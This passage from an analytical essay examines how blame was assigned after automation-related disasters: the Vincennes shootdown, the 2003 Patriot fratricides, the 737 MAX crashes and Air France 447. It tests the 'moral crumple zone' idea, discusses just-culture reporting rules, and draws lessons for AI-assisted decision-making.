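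Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew did not recognise this. The West Point study by Kahn and colleagues goes further and presents the case as algorithm aversion. But the inquiry described errors in reading altitude, speed and bearing, which operators had to interpret themselves, and misreading a number is different from rejecting a machine's advice. The crew also had reasons to expect an attack, because intelligence had warned of one that weekend and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS *Stark*, the year before.

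Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official investigation. When its findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that investigators had blamed the sailors and not Aegis. But Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays of approaching targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The changes suggest that the design had made the data easy to misread. Carlucci and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the mistakes were not due to negligence, and the navy disciplined nobody. One person had received an administrative censure, but Carlucci's memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) ordered it withdrawn. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without accepting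 legal liability.

The *Stark*'s captain fared worse. He did not fire on the Iraqi jet whose missiles killed 37 of his crew, and the navy relieved him of command and reprimanded him. A captain who compared the two cases could conclude that holding fire was the greater risk to a career, though two cases do not establish a policy. That conclusion would raise B in the earlier threshold and lead the captain to fire on weaker evidence.

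### Patriot batteries, 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles and can fire at them, either automatically or after an operator approves. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and attacked it.

A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed the missile was heading for them and had about a minute to decide. The electronic signal they could have used to identify the aircraft was probably not working, and the battery had no direct link to headquarters. The board also found that the system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were much too broad for the threat in Iraq.

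In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. According to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, it found that a series of human and machine failures had contributed to the incidents, including unsuitable displays, software and operating procedures. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said the training relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement. In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the shot, as that mode required.

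The crews' task was hard, as the review's figures also show. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missiles at targets that Patriot was defending. If each sortie had passed a battery once, and the system had mistaken only one in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. Operators were trained to react quickly to missiles, so they needed to know that nearly everything in the sky was friendly.

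The navy had organised its crews differently. On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors work on identifying each contact, and training manuals warn that parts of the system can fail. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita conclude that neither approach removes the risk, since the army's crews trusted their system too much and the *Vincennes* crew misread theirs. Nobody in the army or at the manufacturer seems to have been prosecuted over the Patriot shootings.

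### Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX to make the aircraft handle acceptably at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the nose down when that sensor indicated that the angle was too high. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, a sensor gave false readings, MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

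The Lion Air pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of the manuals. They faced conflicting speed and altitude readings and a stall warning, and the nose kept dropping for no reason they could see. They could have noticed the trim wheels turning beside their knees and used an existing procedure to cut power to the motor that was moving the tail. The Ethiopian pilots had more information, because Boeing had issued a bulletin after the first crash. They cut the power, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

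Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. The Ethiopian report focused on MCAS, and American and French investigators objected that it said too little about the crew. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that pilots had not responded as Boeing had assumed they would when it classified the hazard. Boeing had some warning of this. Congressional investigators found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took over ten seconds to respond to a similar fault and judged the result catastrophic.

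The US Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. Under an agreement that postponed prosecution, Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts charged. The department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* sets out what followed. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. A judge rejected a proposed guilty plea that December. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute, and in November the judge dismissed the charge.

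In return, Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families and safety measures, and could choose its own compliance consultant (Fortune, 2025). Judge Reed O'Connor said the deal failed to secure the accountability needed to keep the flying public safe (Insurance Journal, 2026), but held that he had no authority to refuse it. The Fifth Circuit left the dismissal standing in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) and declined in May to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot at Boeing, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

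### Air France 447, 2009

Air France 447 was crossing the Atlantic at night on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the Airbus A330 switched to a control mode without its usual protection against stalling. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled. It hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

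The *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's civil air accident investigation agency, explains how the displays misled the crew. The computers detected that the airspeeds disagreed but did not display a message about it. Instead, the pilots saw a rapid series of messages about the consequences. The flight director, a pair of bars that guides the pilot's inputs, disappeared and came back several times, and may have indicated that pulling up was right. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. It later stopped and started because the system treated its angle readings as invalid whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. The warning could therefore stop when the stall was at its worst and return as the aircraft began to recover.

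The pilots noticed that they had lost their speed readings but never called for the procedure for this, and they never identified the stall. They still had instruments showing the aircraft's pitch, engine thrust and altitude, and the speed displays were wrong for about a minute at most. But the A330 had no direct display of the angle of attack, and neither co-pilot had trained for flying manually or losing airspeed readings at high altitude.

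BEA listed the crew's inappropriate control inputs and failure to recognise the stall among the events that led to the crash, and attributed them to training, display design and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. It also compared the flight with 17 similar events, in which crews rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed and many thought the stall warning was false. BEA concluded that other crews might well have reacted to the first stall warning as this one did. The comparison is a useful test of blame because it judges the pilots against their colleagues instead of a perfect pilot. It does not excuse the sustained pull on the controls, since the other crews came through those events safely.

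### The case against Airbus and Air France

French courts took nearly 17 years to convict Airbus and Air France over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. Investigating judges dropped the case in 2019, and an appeals chamber revived it in 2021. In 2023 a trial court acquitted both companies, finding that they had been imprudent in some respects but that there was no indisputable causal link with the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), which is less than €1,000 for each person who died.

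The court's summary of its reasons, the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), finds four faults by Airbus:

- it did not add a message telling crews the cause of the failure after the first incidents in which three speed sensors iced up;
- it had not introduced a stall-recovery procedure before the accident, though experts said the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet;
- it rated the loss of airspeed as "major" when a rating of "hazardous" would have allowed the regulator to act; and
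- it was slow to warn the airlines.

Air France's faults were inadequate training and failing to act on its crews' experience of icing in 2008 and 2009. The court held that each fault had contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths. It rejected the defence that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash.

DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as calling the companies "solely and entirely responsible". That goes further than the court's written summary and is hard to reconcile with BEA's findings on the pilots' control inputs. The difference may be that BEA was explaining how the aircraft crashed, while the court was deciding which of the accused had committed a crime, and the pilots, who had died, were not on trial.

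The conviction is not final. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, which reviews points of law. Airbus pointed out that the ruling contradicted the 2019 dismissal, the 2023 acquittal and the prosecutors' submissions. Air France also said it would appeal. The French pilots' union SNPL welcomed the ruling in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026) and said holding the pilots alone responsible had always been unacceptable.

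### Testing the moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. The claim is that the operator had little control but was blamed anyway, while the organisations behind the system escaped blame.

| Case | Control the operators had | Penalty for operators | Penalty for organisations |
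|---|---|---|---|
| **Vincennes** | Could recheck the data and hold fire | None | None, though the US government paid families |
| **Patriot** | Could refuse to fire, with little time and poor information | None known | None known |
| **737 MAX** | Little in the first crash, somewhat more in the second | None, as the pilots died | Boeing paid, but the charge was dismissed |
| **Air France 447** | Could fly the aircraft, with misleading displays and little training | None, as the pilots died | Both companies convicted and fined, with appeals announced |

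No operator in these cases received a legal penalty, so the outcomes do not support Elish's claim if blame means punishment. But they are weaker evidence against it than they seem, because the airline pilots had died and could not be punished, and the armed forces had their own reasons to protect crews who had followed their training. Of the two criminal cases, one ended in a conviction in France and the other in a dismissal in the United States, so the law does not reliably hold manufacturers to account either.

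The claim is more accurate if blame means the explanation people give first. Early reports on the *Vincennes* blamed the men, and the defence in the Air France trial blamed the pilots. The Fifth Circuit attributed the 737 MAX crashes to "pilots' unfamiliarity" with Boeing's changes, a phrase that puts the pilots' ignorance first even though Boeing had withheld the information. Prosecutors charged Boeing only after a second crash and two years of investigation, and a court convicted Airbus only after 17 years. Some operators' reputations may suffer for that long, even if the companies are eventually held responsible.

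Elish used Air France 447 to develop the idea, so it cannot serve as an independent test. The *Vincennes* is a poor match because its crew had correct data and the authority to wait. The first 737 MAX crash is the closest match on how much control the crew had, but its manufacturer paid far more than in any of the other cases. A better example for Elish is a 2018 crash outside aviation, in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking away from the road. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, while prosecutors brought no criminal charge against Uber. The driver survived, was a civilian and had no institution to protect her. These facts may predict who is punished better than the person's degree of control does.

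### Just culture and the reporting of errors

Punishing operators can also stop others from reporting mistakes. Aviation tries to prevent this through "just culture", which the European Union's Regulation 376/2014 defines as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for actions and decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. Pilots and controllers must report specified events within 72 hours, and employers generally may not use the reports against them. The protection is incomplete because national criminal law still applies.

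In the United States, pilots can send confidential reports to NASA. If a pilot broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty, as long as no crime or accident was involved and the pilot has a clean recent record. The FAA had NASA take over collecting the reports in 1976 because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences.

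Some evidence suggests that such rules work. Denmark made reporting confidential and free of punishment in 2001, and reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to over 900. But the same law made reporting compulsory, so the immunity may not explain the whole increase. In the Netherlands, controllers' incident reports reportedly fell by half after prosecutors charged three controllers over a 1998 near-collision at Amsterdam's airport. Neither country had a comparison group, though both changes fit the explanation that fear of punishment discourages reporting.

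A willingness to report is useful only if the reports are complete and someone acts on them. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and survived by cutting power to the motor that adjusts the tail. In the log, they recorded faulty speed and altitude readings but left out the stall warning and how they had recovered. Nobody has shown that they feared punishment, and they may have thought the faults they listed were enough for the engineers. Air France pilots did report icing incidents, and the Paris Court of Appeal faulted the airline for how it handled them.

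Just culture is harder to apply to a decision to kill. An officer who reports approving a wrong target may be describing a crime, and the victims' families deserve more than a safety lesson. Armed forces partly solve this problem for aircraft accidents by running a confidential safety investigation separately from the one that can lead to discipline. Doing the same for AI-assisted strikes would let officers describe how they used the system, while still allowing them to be prosecuted on other evidence.

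### What applies to AI

The most directly applicable lesson concerns designers' assumptions about people. Airbus and Boeing both assumed that pilots would diagnose a failure quickly, and both classified the danger on that basis. An AI system that hands control to a person when its confidence is low depends on the same assumption. Testers can check it by presenting ordinary crews with the failure without warning, instead of asking whether an ideal crew could cope.

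The 737 MAX also shows the danger of changing software without telling its users. Boeing could have told pilots when MCAS would activate, but developers who retrain an AI model may be unable to tell users everything that changed, because retraining can alter the model's behaviour in ways they did not intend.

AI failures may also be harder to notice. The autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected, which was a clear sign that something was wrong. Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors are often plausible but false outputs. An officer who receives a wrong but convincing label gets no alarm and has no obvious moment to take over.

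Investigations involving AI will also be harder. Engineers could trace the silent stall warning to the 60-knot rule, but they may find no equivalent rule in a neural network. Even for the 2009 crash, BEA could not establish exactly what the flight director had shown the pilot, because the aircraft did not record the position of the flight director's bars. BEA recommended filming the instrument panel. An inquiry into an AI-assisted strike would also need to know which version of the software was running and what data it had received.

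### Hindsight and missing successes

Investigators know the outcome, which makes the right choice look more obvious than it was. A reader who knows that Flight 655 was an airliner notices every sign that it was climbing, but the ship's crew had to pick out those signs from among false reports during a gun battle. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who know an outcome overestimate how predictable it was, even when asked to ignore what they know.

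Investigators also study cases because they went badly. Suppose crews override a system 100 times, preventing an accident in 90 cases and causing one in the other ten. Investigators would see only the ten accidents and might conclude that crews should trust the system more. They could just as easily make the opposite mistake if the published accidents all involved people who followed a machine. Four famous cases therefore cannot show how often operators rely on automation too much or too little.

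Near misses can fill part of the gap, but they can also give false reassurance. All 17 crews in BEA's comparison survived. If they were a random sample of crews facing that failure, their survival would still be consistent with a crash rate as high as 16 percent. An airline that counted only the safe landings could easily have thought the problem was under control.
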